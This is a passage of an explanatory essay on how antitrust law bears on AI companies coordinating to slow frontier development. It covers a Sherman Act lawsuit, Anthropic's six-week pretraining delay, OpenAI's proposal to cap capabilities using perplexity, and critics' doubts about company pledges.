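Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The ban doesn't cover a company that slows down by itself, because it has made no agreement. Rivals that agree to improve their products more slowly are limiting competition, and may break the law even if they have good reasons. In the example, the joint delay that would benefit all the companies is therefore legally riskier than one company delaying alone, which leaves that company 7 worse off.

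Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors talk about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports. They described a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and cited Amodei's waiver request as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. They did not allege that the safety concerns were fake.

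Contrary to the companies' framing, the plaintiffs also argued that a slowdown would reduce the value of paid AI subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A subscriber who expects a much better model every few months may well see a delay as a loss, even if next year's model is still better than this year's.

Whatever its outcome, the case gives companies, unlike governments negotiating a treaty, a reason to avoid the language of mutual gains. "We have decided to delay our model" is legally safer than "We are all delaying our models because we all benefit", though the second would do more to reassure a rival that is waiting to see who else will hold back.

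American officials have been unsympathetic to requests for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (a moat is a barrier that keeps competitors out) reports that companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had spoken of a narrow one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both safety regulation and permission to limit development together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a "ruse". These critics found talk of shared benefits suspicious because companies that fix prices also benefit together.

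Lawyers disagree about how much the companies need an antitrust waiver. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), almost none of the experts wanted Congress to pass a special exemption, but many would have welcomed guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department, for example, can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One expert doubted that safety can ever excuse a loss of competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defense for professional engineers' ban on competitive bidding. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

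Europe has no equivalent waiver. Constantin notes that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only safe harbor it has since created for standards agreed by competitors covers sustainability. Sharing test methods or accident reports probably carries less legal risk than agreeing on how fast to improve a product. If so, companies can most easily cooperate on the measures that slow them down least.

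### How large is a six-week delay?

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic was not responding to an accident. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

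*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project instead estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities, and their median was 2 to 3 days.

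Both descriptions can be right. The estimated worldwide delay of two or three days is only about 5% to 7% of the six weeks by which Anthropic delayed its own training run. The worldwide delay is shorter because other companies can keep training and Anthropic's smaller experiments continue. As in the second row of the example, Anthropic bears most of the burden, while its rivals' decisions determine most of the benefit. But the forecasters' figure covers only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, so the benefit could be larger if Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

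Observers should also learn more about a company from an act that requires it to give up something substantial than from one that requires little. Suppose 90% of companies that take catastrophe seriously would issue a statement in favor of slowing down, and so would 70% of those that mainly want good publicity. An observer who initially thought a company was equally likely to be either kind should put the chance that it is serious at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%, after reading its statement. Suppose also that half of the serious companies would accept a six-week delay, but only 10% of the others would. An observer who started with the same odds and saw only the delay should put the chance at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%.

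Outsiders can't easily tell how much a delay set a company back. Anthropic might have been ready to train in November, or it might have needed some of the extra weeks anyway. A state that cancels a training run has the same trouble proving its restraint to a rival. Embedded evaluators could help, since they could see the original schedule and say whether the company changed it.

In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded in 2025, Amodei said Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for about six months over safety. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader points out that the November announcement involved other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

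### Limits that every company could accept

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They presented restraint as a sacrifice, but OpenAI gives up nothing until it has to make that choice.

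A common limit needs a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the n words that actually come next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model assigns three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit might require extra safeguards before a company trains a model with perplexity below a given number.

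Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so a company could obey the limit and still keep making its models more capable.

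The two companies agree that some kind of pacing would be good for everyone, but negotiations will still be hard because each measure would restrict some companies more than others. Publishing figures that a rival can check seems more useful here than finding a better name for the agreement.

### What critics say about the pledges

Many people doubt that companies will make sacrifices when it matters. A statement organized by the Center for AI Safety on November 18 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. According to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026), more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. Signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so the signatures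 show widespread distrust of Anthropic but no agreement on what it should do instead.

The dropped commitments are a serious problem for anyone relying on company promises. A company facing the payoffs in the example would prefer not to be bound to delay alone, but a rival that sees it drop one promise will expect it to keep the next only while doing so is convenient. The November delay doesn't fully solve this problem, because Anthropic chose it and could have ended it at any time. The Paris Call's promise of outside testing leaves companies similar discretion.

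In his November essay, Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. He considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that a race that improves safety isn't worthwhile if even the winner's standards are far too low and the competition also brings superintelligence closer.

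Huamani and Chan report that OpenAI said it would hold off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. The delay looks costly, and it may reduce the pressure to launch products quickly. But a company can have many reasons to postpone a share sale, and the delay doesn't limit what OpenAI trains.

### Would different wording change an executive's mind?

None of the experiments described so far tested executives deciding whether to hold back a product, and this research provides less evidence about company leaders than about any other audience for AI restraint. The most similar participants were the craftspeople and the politicians, who responded to wording, but only in hypothetical choices. The research on bonuses suggests that such effects can almost vanish in real workplaces.

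Researchers could begin with managers at ordinary technology firms, describing the same three-month delay to some as protecting next year's product and to others as giving up this year's sales. They could also tell half of the managers that competitors had committed to the same delay. If executives reason as the example suggests, the competitors' commitment should matter far more than the description, but only when the managers believe someone will enforce it.
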